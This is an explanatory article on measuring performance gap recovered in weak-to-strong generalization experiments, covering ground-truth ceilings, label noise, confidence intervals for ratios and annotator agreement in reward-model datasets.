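# Measuring performance gap recovery when no ground-truth ceiling exists

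## What performance gap recovered measures and where it needs ground truth

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of its ability a strong model shows when it learns a task only from a weaker model's labels. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) while studying a problem they expect from future AI systems. Developers steer today's language models largely through people's ratings of their output, but if a model one day writes a million lines of very complicated code, people will not be able to rate it reliably. Burns and colleagues had no such model to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman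 student.

### The three-model experiment

The experiment requires a task with gold labels, which the researchers treat as the truth even if some are wrong. The researchers then train three models.

1. The weak supervisor. They fine-tune a small pretrained language model (that is, they continue its training on the task at hand) with gold labels from half of the dataset. They run it on the other half and save its predictions. Its score on a separate test set is the floor.
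2. The strong student. They fine-tune a much larger model on the saved predictions, mistakes included. No gold label enters this step.
3. The ceiling model. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels. Its test score is the ceiling, which Burns and colleagues take to represent the strong model's full ability on the task.

Burns and colleagues expected the student to land somewhere between the two endpoints. A large pretrained model, they reasoned, already has good internal representations of many tasks, so the weak labels only have to point to the right one. But the student could also learn to reproduce its supervisor's errors. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0, as EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, points out. The formula is

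$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of the test questions right, the student 75 and the ceiling model 80. The student gained 15 points out of a possible 20, so PGR is 0.75. PGR is above 1 if the student beats the ceiling model, and negative if the student does worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes a negative case, in which the supervisor scores 68.17 per cent, the student 67.03 and the ceiling model 72.15, for a PGR of about −0.29.

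PGR differs from raw gain, which is the student's score minus the supervisor's, because it divides that gain by the gap. Burns and colleagues also tested their set-up on images, using AlexNet, an early neural network for classifying pictures, as a supervisor with 56.6 per cent accuracy. One student reached 60.7 per cent against a ceiling of 63.7, and a stronger one reached 64.2 against a ceiling of 74.9. The stronger student gained nearly twice as many points, but its PGR was lower (41.5 per cent against 57.8) because its gap was much larger.

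Weak-to-Strong Generalization tested the GPT-4 family of models as it stood in 2023, so its headline results are now dated. It used 22 language benchmarks, converted into yes-or-no questions on topics such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. When a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised GPT-4, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a confidence loss to the training objective raised recovery to nearly 80 per cent, including for the smallest supervisor and largest student, where the median had been only about 25 per cent. This extra term pulls the student towards its own current prediction, rounded to a firm yes or no, even where the weak label disagrees. For the largest students, it carried up to three quarters of the weight in the objective.

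Results were weaker outside the benchmarks. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40 per cent when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, which involves predicting which of two responses a person preferred, plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Burns and colleagues stress that none of their methods worked in every setting.

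EleutherAI's replication used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with eight billion. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover; on four others, all three models scored almost perfectly. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's private models. The confidence loss did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with Burns and colleagues' earlier results, in which the confidence loss helped little when the two models were close in size.

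### Four uses of ground truth

In this experiment, the researchers use gold labels to train the supervisor, train the ceiling model, score all three models on the test set, and help choose among methods. The formula shows only some of these uses, and gold labels are harder to do without for some purposes than for others.

Ground truth is easiest to give up for training the supervisor. The gold labels there serve only to produce a teacher of middling quality, and in the situation the experiment imitates, people would do the teaching themselves. Ground truth is harder to give up for training the ceiling model, because the ceiling determines the denominator. A researcher with a trusted test set but no ceiling model can still report the raw gain, which is 15 points in the worked example, but cannot tell whether that is most of what the strong model could have gained or a small part of it.

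Ground truth matters most for scoring. The floor, the student's score and the ceiling are all test results, so a researcher without a trusted test can't measure the student's raw gain over the floor or the performance gap recovered.

Choosing among methods can be an easily overlooked use of ground truth. Someone who tries ten training methods and keeps the one with the best test score has used gold labels to decide how the student is trained, even though the student never saw one. Burns and colleagues disclose that they checked their students against ground truth many times while developing methods, and they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. EleutherAI used only weak labels to decide when to stop training its students, which is also possible on a task with no gold labels.

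Burns and colleagues write in a footnote that for tasks humans cannot evaluate, "we will not have access to ground truth labels". They used the labels for scientific purposes, which is reasonable because testing a method on problems with known answers is a good way to find out whether it works at all. The difficulty begins when researchers apply the same ratio to tasks without known answers. EleutherAI draws a related conclusion from the variation in its results across datasets. Even if a student happens to generalize in the desired direction, someone has to verify that it did, using a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

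### Preference pairs, reward models, judges and win rates

Much of what people ask of a language model has no answer that can be looked up, unlike the question of whether Los Angeles gets less rain than Boston. For these requests, researchers usually collect preferences. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a medium-level sudoku puzzle. One response claims to have attached a puzzle. The other explains that a sudoku has 81 squares and starts describing how to fill them in. Neither contains a puzzle, and it is not obvious which one a labeller should prefer.

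A reward model learns from such pairs to give each response a numerical score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. In the version that Burns and colleagues use, the predicted probability that a person preferred the second response is $\sigma(r_2 - r_1)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Developers train assistants by reinforcing responses that a reward model scores highly. To test the reward model, they measure pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that the gold label marks as preferred. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. PGR is calculated the same way for this task as for others. The supervisor, student and ceiling model are all reward models, and people's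 recorded choices are the gold labels.

Performance is harder to measure when models write text themselves, because nobody has labelled the new text. Researchers then need an evaluator, which may be a person, a reward model or a judge, which is a language model prompted to grade a response or choose between two. They often report a win rate, which is how often the evaluator prefers the tested model's response to a fixed opponent's response to the same prompt. The opponent is often an earlier version of the same model. A win rate of 50 per cent means that the evaluator prefers each model equally often.

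Pairwise accuracy and win rate are easy to confuse because both are percentages. Pairwise accuracy is how often a model's choices match labels that people have already given. Win rate is how often one evaluator prefers a model's new text to that of a particular opponent, so changing the evaluator or opponent can change the win rate even if the model stays the same.

### Four ways a ceiling can fail

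PGR assumes that the ceiling is a real upper endpoint with a trustworthy score. This assumption can fail in at least four ways, and several can occur in the same experiment.

Gold labels can be noisy or contested. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined a public collection of preference pairs, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The main analysis keeps only the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. Even on these pairs, the crowd and the experts chose different winners 9.2 per cent of the time. Jha treats this as a minimum, since pairs on which people agree are likely to be easier; over the whole collection, the two experts disagreed with each other about half the time. This is one preprint by one author, but the consequence for a ceiling does not depend on the exact figure. A model that had learned the crowd's preferences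 perfectly would still lose points on a test the experts had labelled, and someone reading only its score could mistake the loss for a lack of ability.

Ground truth can be unreliable even for tasks with definite answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or made no physical sense.

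A task may also have no gold labels for the output, only an evaluator's judgment of it. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) tests models on questions from four domains, including baking and philosophy, using a preference model to compare each trained model with a fixed baseline. Models trained on human labels scored 53.9 per cent on average, while models trained on a small model's labels scored 55.8 per cent, or 56.6 per cent with the paper's own method. If the human-label result is the ceiling, the weakly supervised students are above it. These percentages can't show whether the weak labels taught better writing or just writing that this preference model happens to score highly.

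*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended responses, gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. The correlation with average human ratings was only 0.330 for reward-model scores and 0.305 for language-model judges' scores, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking.

In mathematics and science, it is often possible to check the final answer but very hard to check the reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students review solutions to 146 competition problems by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The final answer was correct in 80.1 per cent of cases, but the reasoning was sound in only 39.7 per cent. On the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, 13 of 31 answers were correct, and none of those 13 had sound reasoning.

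Newer models look better on a comparable check. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 (about 16 per cent) contained a reasoning error, compared with roughly half in the earlier study. Different marking rules probably explain some of the gap. Guo and colleagues failed a solution for a logical gap or an unjustified conclusion, whereas Yeadon and colleagues counted only false statements, including those that didn't affect the answer, and accepted omitted proofs. Whatever the true error rate, a PGR based on final answers measures only the recovery of final answers, so a student could reach a PGR of 1 and still reason worse than the ceiling model.

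The last failure can occur even when the labels and the test are flawless, because training on gold labels does not always elicit the strong model's full ability. Wen and colleagues developed a method in which a pretrained model generates its own labels, choosing a set that is logically consistent and in which each label is easy to predict from the others. Training on these labels did as well as training on gold labels on two benchmarks with definite answers, one on common misconceptions and one on school mathematics. On a set of preference pairs, it clearly beat training on human labels. Some of that gap may come from noise in the human training labels, since a single annotator labeled each pair, while the test used the majority vote of four people. Even so, a researcher who used the model trained on human labels as the ceiling would have set the ceiling too low.

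*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports a milder case among reward models. On average, its best weakly supervised students scored 0.11 points higher than the strong model trained on gold labels, a difference small enough to treat as a tie.

*Third Eye* (Dutta, Sneha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap in small language models trained on mathematics and coding problems. Training on the reference solutions left the models 11.56 points lower on a combined score than training on their own solutions that had passed an automatic check. The paper warns against concluding that correct reference solutions are inherently worse teaching material. The reference solutions were much shorter, and models trained on them produced shorter answers and more code with syntax errors. Whatever the explanation, using a ceiling model with the same handicap to calculate PGR would make any student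 look closer to full recovery than it was.

Gold labels are sometimes necessary. Wen and colleagues built a test where the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. A model cannot guess such an arbitrary preference without labels, and their label-free method did no better than chance.

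## How noise and scale affect the ratio

PGR is an estimate even when the gold labels are sound and the ceiling model is good, because each of the three test scores used to compute it contains measurement noise. If the gap between floor and ceiling is small, ordinary noise can produce almost any PGR.

### Dividing by a small gap

Write $F$, $S$ and $C$ for the floor, the student's score and the ceiling, $D$ for the gap $C - F$, and $R$ for PGR, so that $R = (S - F)/D$. Measuring the student's score one point too high raises $R$ by $1/D$. The same mistake in the ceiling lowers $R$ by about $R/D$, and in the floor it lowers $R$ by about $(1-R)/D$. If the three errors are independent, the squares of these effects add up:

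$$\text{Var}(R) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(S) + R^2\,\text{Var}(C) + (1-R)^2\,\text{Var}(F)}{D^2}$$

The standard error of $R$, or its typical error, is the square root of this variance. If the noise in the scores stays the same, halving the gap doubles the standard error. Noise in the student's score counts in full whatever the value of $R$. Noise in the ceiling has little effect when $R$ is near 0, as does noise in the floor when $R$ is near 1.

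For a score that is just the share of questions a model gets right, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, where $a$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of questions, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose three models each take a separate test of 1,000 items and score 70, 72 and 75 per cent. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is respectable. $R$ is 2/5, or 0.40. With the variances in squared points, its standard error is

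$$\frac{\sqrt{2.02 + 0.16 \times 1.88 + 0.36 \times 2.10}}{5} \approx 0.35$$

The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from −0.29 to 1.09, so the student may have recovered the whole gap or done worse than its supervisor.

Scores of 70, 78 and 90 per cent also give an $R$ of 0.40, but the gap is 20 points, so the standard error falls to 0.08. Getting the same precision with the five-point gap would take nearly 19,000 items per model. Burns and colleagues tested their chess models on 5,000 puzzles, which would still leave a standard error of 0.16 in the five-point example.

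The same magnification appears in published results. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports one student's accuracy as 0.775 ± 0.009 and its PGR as 0.421 ± 0.042. The PGR error is almost five times the accuracy error because the gap between floor and ceiling is only about 0.21. Dividing 0.009 by 0.21 gives very nearly the reported 0.042, so the calculation seems to treat the floor and ceiling as free of error. If they varied as much as the student's score, the PGR error would be about 0.052. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide to confidence limits, advises against this shortcut because it often understates the uncertainty.

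### Shared test items and repeated training runs

Testing all three models on the same items usually reduces the noise. If the test set happens to be unusually hard, all three scores tend to fall together. The student's error enters $R$ with weight 1, the ceiling's with weight $-R$, and the floor's with weight $-(1-R)$. These weights sum to zero, so a shift common to all three scores cancels.

To take advantage of this, Miller recommends calculating standard errors from the differences between models on each question. The same idea extends to PGR. For each item $i$, the researcher calculates

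$$u_i = s_i - R\,c_i - (1-R)\,f_i$$

where $s_i$, $c_i$ and $f_i$ are 1 if the student, ceiling model and supervisor got that item right and 0 otherwise. The standard error of $R$ is then the standard error of the average $u_i$, divided by $D$. If the item scores of each pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the five-point example falls from 0.35 to 0.25. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.16.

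Pairing reduces what *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Sampling a model's answers at random adds prediction noise, because the model may get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise.

Items that come in groups carry less information than the same number of unrelated items. Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items, one per candidate answer, and a model that misunderstands the question is likely to get several of them wrong. Their reward-modelling data is also grouped, with several responses to the same conversation. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the groups and 0.44 without.

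Even a correct standard error from the test items applies only to the three particular models tested. A researcher usually wants to know how well a training method works, and the same method produces a different model with each random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training data. *Phantom Gains* (2026) gives results for a majority-voting method of self-improvement with three seeds, all on the same 175 problems. With the first seed, the model learned 20 problems and lost 11 that it had previously solved, so a researcher who ran only that seed would have reported an improvement. With the second it learned 19 and lost 29, and with the third it learned 18 and lost 24.

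To include this variation, a researcher adds the variance between training runs, divided by the number of runs, to each of the three variances in the formula. Suppose scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point and the researcher trains each model once. The standard error of 0.25 from the paired test then goes back up to 0.35, which cancels the benefit of pairing. Even an unlimited number of test items would only lower it to about 0.25.

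Detecting a small difference can take many runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) estimates how many are needed to compare two neural networks, one with memory and one without, on a reinforcement-learning task. Detecting a true difference of 20 points takes 3 runs with different seeds, 10 points takes 11, and 5 points takes 43. These numbers probably don't carry over to language models, but halving the difference should still roughly quadruple the number of runs. More runs can't make up for a small test. With 64 test maps, no number of runs could establish the memoryless network's score to within five points.

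In weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor's errors pass into the student's training labels. A supervisor that turns out worse than usual may therefore lower both $F$ and $S$, so the two scores are not independent. The safest approach is to repeat the whole process, retraining the supervisor as well as the student.

Ordinary practice probably falls well short of this. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

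### Intervals when the gap may be zero

The variance formula is an approximation that works when the error in the gap is small compared with the gap. In the five-point example with separate tests, the gap has a standard error of 2 points, so roughly one experiment in 160 would measure the ceiling at or below the floor. With a three-point gap and the same standard error, about one in 15 would. As the measured gap shrinks towards zero, $R$ grows without limit, and it changes sign when the gap becomes negative.

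Franz explains that if the denominator has a normal distribution, the ratio has no expected value or variance. Rare values are so extreme that an average over repeated experiments never converges. In the worst case, where the numerator and denominator are independent and both centred on zero, the average of a thousand ratios is no more informative than a single ratio.

A negative gap also reverses the meaning of the measure. If the supervisor scores 72 per cent, the ceiling model 71 and the student 70, the student is worse than both but has a PGR of 2. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid whenever the weak model beats the ceiling. That is sensible, but a barely positive gap is nearly as bad.

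Fieller developed a method for ratios in the 1930s and 1940s that avoids the division. Take a candidate value $r$ and ask whether the student's score is compatible with a point that lies a fraction $r$ of the way from floor to ceiling. The quantity to test is

$$S - F - r(C - F)$$

This is a weighted sum of scores with an ordinary standard error. The 95 per cent confidence set contains every value of $r$ for which the sum is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

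von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, describe three possible results. If the gap is clearly different from zero, the set is an ordinary interval, though often a lopsided one. If the gap could be zero, the set is infinitely wide. It then either excludes one stretch of values or excludes nothing at all. The table compares Fieller's method with the simple interval for three experiments with the same PGR, each with a separate test of 1,000 items per model.

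| Floor, student, ceiling (%) | PGR | Standard error | Simple 95% interval | Fieller 95% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 78, 90 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.24 to 0.56 | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| 70, 72, 75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.29 to 1.09 | −0.92 to 1.32 |
| 70, 71.2, 73 | 0.40 | 0.59 | −0.75 to 1.55 | every number |

A confidence set that contains every number is the right answer when the data can't establish that there is a gap. Von Luxburg and Franz cite proofs that any method that always gives finite limits can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. In an example Franz gives from real data, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while all the other methods he applied gave upper limits below 10.

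The simple interval is fine when the denominator is far enough from zero. Franz's rule is that the denominator's standard error should be less than a third of its size. The five-point example fails this rule if the models are tested on separate items, because the standard error is 40 per cent of the gap. It passes if the models share test items and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, which reduces the standard error to 28 per cent of the gap.

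The bootstrap is a popular alternative because it needs no variance formula. The researcher draws a new test set at random from the existing items, allowing repeats and keeping the three models' results on each item together. She recalculates PGR, repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of results. She can resample the training runs as well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) resampled both test items and five training seeds for a ratio of the same form. That ratio measures the share of the benefit of training on hard questions that a model gets from training on easy ones.

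The ordinary bootstrap shares the simple interval's weakness of giving finite limits when the gap may be zero. Franz recommends a variant by Hwang, which applies the bootstrap to Fieller's test statistic and can produce infinite limits. He also warns that if researchers publish a ratio only when its interval is finite, the published intervals can contain the true value much less than 95 per cent of the time.

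### Averaging over tasks

Researchers often want one PGR for many tasks. They can average the PGRs from each task, or average the scores first and calculate a single PGR from those averages. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose that on one task the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling model 80, for a PGR of 0.50. On a second task, they score 80, 83 and 82, for a PGR of 1.50. The two ratios average 1.00, which looks like full recovery. But the student gained 13 points across both tasks, where the gaps total 22, so the ratio of averages is 0.59. If the student had scored 79 on the second task, the average of ratios would have dropped to 0.00, but the ratio of averages only to 0.41.

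The ratio of averages is more stable because it weights each task's PGR by the size of its gap:

$$\frac{\sum_k D_k R_k}{\sum_k D_k}$$

In a ratio of averages, a task with a gap of 2 points gets a tenth of the weight of a task with a gap of 20. An average of ratios weights both equally, so a few points of noise on the small-gap task can outweigh the results from all the other tasks. Some published tables contain PGRs above 1,000 per cent, and a single such entry can determine the average.

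The ratio of averages also has drawbacks, because it treats a point of accuracy as equally valuable on every task and a few tasks with large gaps can dominate it. It is a better estimate of the total share of points recovered, but a reader interested in how a method does on a typical task may prefer the median of the task ratios. Burns and colleagues report the median for their language benchmarks. A few extreme ratios hardly affect the median, though it is still unreliable if many of the gaps are small.

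With several supervisors, *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* calculates a PGR against each weak model and averages the results. These ratios are hard to compare even without noise, because a better supervisor raises the floor. A student at 75 per cent under a ceiling of 80 has a PGR of 0.75 if its supervisor scored 60, but only 0.50 if its supervisor scored 70. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) concludes from its results that the variation in PGR across weak models gives no meaningful insight.

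The right standard error for an average over tasks also depends on whether the claim is about those tasks only or about tasks in general. Resampling items and training runs is enough for the narrower claim, but the general claim treats the tasks as a sample, so they need to be resampled too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that resampling tasks gave much wider intervals because performance varied so much between tasks.

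### Random and systematic label errors

Noise also enters through the test labels. Random errors are surprisingly harmless to the expected value of PGR. Suppose that each item has two possible answers and that a share $e$ of the gold labels are wrong, independently of the items' content and the models' answers. A model with true accuracy $A$ gets credit in two situations: the model and the label are both right, with probability $A(1-e)$, or both are wrong and therefore agree, with probability $(1-A)e$. Its measured accuracy is

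$$A(1-e) + (1-A)e = e + (1-2e)A$$

The first $e$ is the same for every model, so subtracting one score from another removes it. The factor $(1-2e)$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of PGR, so it cancels as well. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, true accuracies of 70, 72 and 75 per cent become measured accuracies of 62, 63.2 and 65 per cent, and PGR is 0.40 in both cases.

The precision gets much worse, however, because the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3. With separate tests, the standard error rises from 0.35 to 0.63. With shared items and a correlation of 0.5, it rises from 0.25 to 0.41. Here a wrong label only reverses the sign of $u_i$ for that item, so the noise in the numerator stays the same and the standard error grows by exactly $1/(1-2e)$. As $e$ approaches one half, the gap shrinks to zero and PGR becomes impossible to measure.

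This cancellation depends on the errors being random. People tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of items, and some models are more likely than others to make the same mistakes. Consider a test of 1,000 items with 100 wrong labels. On the 900 correctly labelled items, the supervisor is right on 675, the student on 720 and the ceiling model on 765. The table shows possible results on the other 100.

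| Agreement with the 100 wrong labels | Truly correct: supervisor, student, ceiling | True PGR | Measured score: supervisor, student, ceiling | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 50, student 50, ceiling 80 | 725, 770, 785 | 0.75 | 725, 770, 845 | 0.38 |
| Supervisor 50, student 80, ceiling 50 | 725, 740, 815 | 0.17 | 725, 800, 815 | 0.83 |

In the first case, the ceiling model has learned the labellers' typical mistakes from its gold training labels. It scores higher on the test for repeating them, which makes the student look worse than it is. In the second, the student shares the mistakes and looks much better than it is. This can happen when an evaluator favours long responses and the student writes longer ones. In both cases 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, so knowing the overall error rate isn't enough to correct PGR or even to tell whether it is too high or too low.

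Noise in the training labels works differently, because it changes the models themselves. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified setting in which supervisor and student are linear models on top of pretrained features. Random noise in the supervisor's training labels makes the supervisor worse, but the student can average away part of that noise if it relies on different features and sees enough weak labels. The paper's lower bound on PGR therefore rises as the training labels get noisier, so a higher PGR can simply mean that the supervisor was worse. In the paper's simulations, PGR can also fall when the supervisor gets more labelled examples, even though the extra examples reduce the error from label noise in both models.

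### Changing the scale of the scores

Multiplying all three scores by the same constant, or adding the same constant to them, does not change PGR. It therefore makes no difference whether the scores are percentages or fractions, or whether they count right answers or wrong ones. Random label errors cancel for the same reason. But many other, equally reasonable changes of scale do change PGR.

Dong and colleagues calculate PGR from squared errors, including on a task in which models estimate people's ages from photographs. Suppose the typical error is 10 years for a supervisor, 8 for its student and 6 for the ceiling model. Measured in years, the student has recovered half the gap. But the squared errors are 100, 64 and 36, which give a PGR of 36/64, or 0.56.

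The difference can be larger with win rates. If the supervisor, student and ceiling model win 50, 70 and 90 per cent of comparisons against a fixed opponent, PGR is 0.50. A researcher could equally use log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the win rate. The three scores are then 0, 0.85 and 2.20, and PGR is 0.39. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, so the step from 70 to 90 counts for more than the step from 50 to 70.

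Log-odds are a natural choice because they reverse the logistic function that reward models use. If a model's reward score exceeded the opponent's by the same amount on every prompt, the log-odds of its win rate would equal that amount. One researcher could therefore report a ratio of 0.50 from the win rates and another 0.39 from the underlying scores, for the same three models and evaluator.

Switching from win rates to log-odds does not change the ranking of training methods when the students share one floor and one ceiling, because the student with the higher win rate also has the higher log-odds. But it can change comparisons between tasks. On a second task, win rates of 50 per cent for the floor, 60 for the student and 70 for the ceiling also give a PGR of 0.50, but the PGR in log-odds is 0.48, compared with 0.39 on the first task. Whether the student recovered the same share of the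 gap on both tasks therefore depends on the scale the researcher chose.

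## Experiments that use human preference labels as the truth

Reward models give researchers the simplest way to calculate PGR on a matter of preference, because the test includes recorded answers and the three models' pairwise accuracies can be used directly in the formula. The ceiling is how often the strong model matches the choices of one group of annotators following one set of instructions, after researchers discarded doubtful cases by one set of rules, whereas on a quiz it is the share of questions the strong model can get right.

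### How often annotators agree

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic built HH-RLHF, a collection of preference pairs. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Anthropic did not filter the workers by how well their labels agreed with other people's. On a sample of about 320 test pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63 per cent of the time, while chance would give 50 per cent.

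Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia used stricter rules for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Three to five people judged each pair, and those who judged code or science needed relevant work experience or a degree. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. They report a weighted kappa of 0.890, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure is high partly because they had already removed much of the disagreement. For the previous version of the dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.843 after removing outlying judgments and 0.878 after also removing ties.

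The labels in UltraFeedback, a third common dataset, come from GPT-4, which rated responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 agreed with individual human annotators 59.7 per cent of the time and with their majority vote 68.6 per cent of the time. Ties counted as a third option, so chance agreement was 33 per cent. The annotators agreed with one another about as often as they agreed with GPT-4. A PGR calculated on UltraFeedback therefore measures the recovery of GPT-4's ratings, which are a substitute for human preferences.

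Other projects found similar rates of agreement between people. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports 62.7 per cent agreement between one annotator and the majority of three others. In *RMB* (2024), students agreed on 70 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 86 per cent of harmlessness comparisons.

Disagreement limits how high a ceiling can go, although the limit can be above the agreement rate. Suppose that one randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, and that a share $m$ of all annotators would prefer the more popular response. The best possible model always picks the more popular response, so it matches the label with probability $m$. Two annotators agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. If $m$ is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 63 per cent means that $m$ is about 0.755, so no model can be expected to score above 75.5 per cent. If the annotators are instead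 unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible score is only 63 per cent. Other patterns fall in between. For an agreement rate $a$,

$$a \;\le\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

This is a rough guide for HH-RLHF, because the 63 per cent measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, and the crowdworkers may have agreed more with each other. But published scores on its helpfulness pairs do cluster just below 75 per cent. Cui and colleagues list 71.0 per cent for their own reward model with 13 billion parameters and 72.0 for one from Meta with 70 billion. Two models with 8 billion parameters reached 72.6 and 71.3 in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. These models had different training data, and the test splits may differ, but the labels seem to limit the score more than model size does, and a lower ceiling leaves less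 room for a gap between it and the weak model's score.

### OpenAI's reward models in 2023

Burns and colleagues relied on the private comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The closest public evidence about such labels is in an earlier OpenAI paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), whose annotators agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time.

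Plain fine-tuning usually gave a PGR of about 10 per cent and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Training a chain of intermediate models, each on the labels of the one before, had helped on chess but made no difference here.

Burns and colleagues did get better results by adding a training step before the student saw any weak labels. They fine-tuned it to predict the text of all the conversations and responses in the comparison data, ignoring which responses people had preferred, to make the features of good and bad responses more prominent inside the model. Some of the responses came from people or from stronger models, so the student may have picked up something from their quality even without preference labels.

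The extra step also improved models trained on gold labels, so Burns and colleagues applied it to the ceiling model too. Suppose the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 61 and the ceiling model 70, for a PGR of 0.10. If the extra step raises the student to 63 and the ceiling model to 72, PGR rises to 0.25, rather than the 0.30 it would reach against the old ceiling. With the adjusted ceiling, Burns and colleagues still found that the extra step improved PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

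Burns and colleagues reached their best PGR, about 30 to 40 per cent, by combining this step with early stopping on gold labels. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, apparently because the student was learning the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best point added about 5 percentage points to PGR, but finding that point required the gold test labels. They call this cheating and say that it isn't a valid method. They also acknowledge that choosing the best of many test scores inflates the result somewhat by chance. The 30 to 40 per cent is therefore an estimate of what a student might achieve if the best stopping point were known.

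### Six datasets and two model families

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, from May 2026, has much more public detail. It uses three helpfulness datasets (the helpful half of HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (the harmless half of HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervises a Llama model with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervises a Qwen model with 8 billion. The researchers trained on one dataset at a time, tested on all three datasets in the same category, and averaged the accuracies over three random seeds.

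The experiments compared four ways of training the student. Plain training uses the supervisor's probabilities as labels. The confidence method adds the loss from Burns and colleagues. In SEAM, the strong model writes rationales and the weak model chooses the final label. The paper's own method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty that grows as the student's internal representations move away from those of the pretrained model.

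The appendix gives the accuracies used to calculate each PGR. The table shows the floors and ceilings when training and test pairs come from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Test pairs | Llama floor, ceiling (%) | Llama gap | Qwen floor, ceiling (%) | Qwen gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 2,332 | 69.47, 72.64 | 3.17 | 71.05, 71.31 | 0.26 |
| HelpSteer3 | 915 | 74.03, 79.34 | 5.31 | 75.74, 79.23 | 3.49 |
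| UltraFeedback | 1,728 | 74.94, 77.31 | 2.37 | 76.97, 77.43 | 0.46 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2,298 | 70.02, 72.54 | 2.52 | 71.80, 72.72 | 0.92 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1,222 | 85.92, 89.28 | 3.36 | 87.97, 88.05 | 0.08 |
| RAIL | 973 | 89.21, 91.06 | 1.85 | 89.31, 91.98 | 2.67 |

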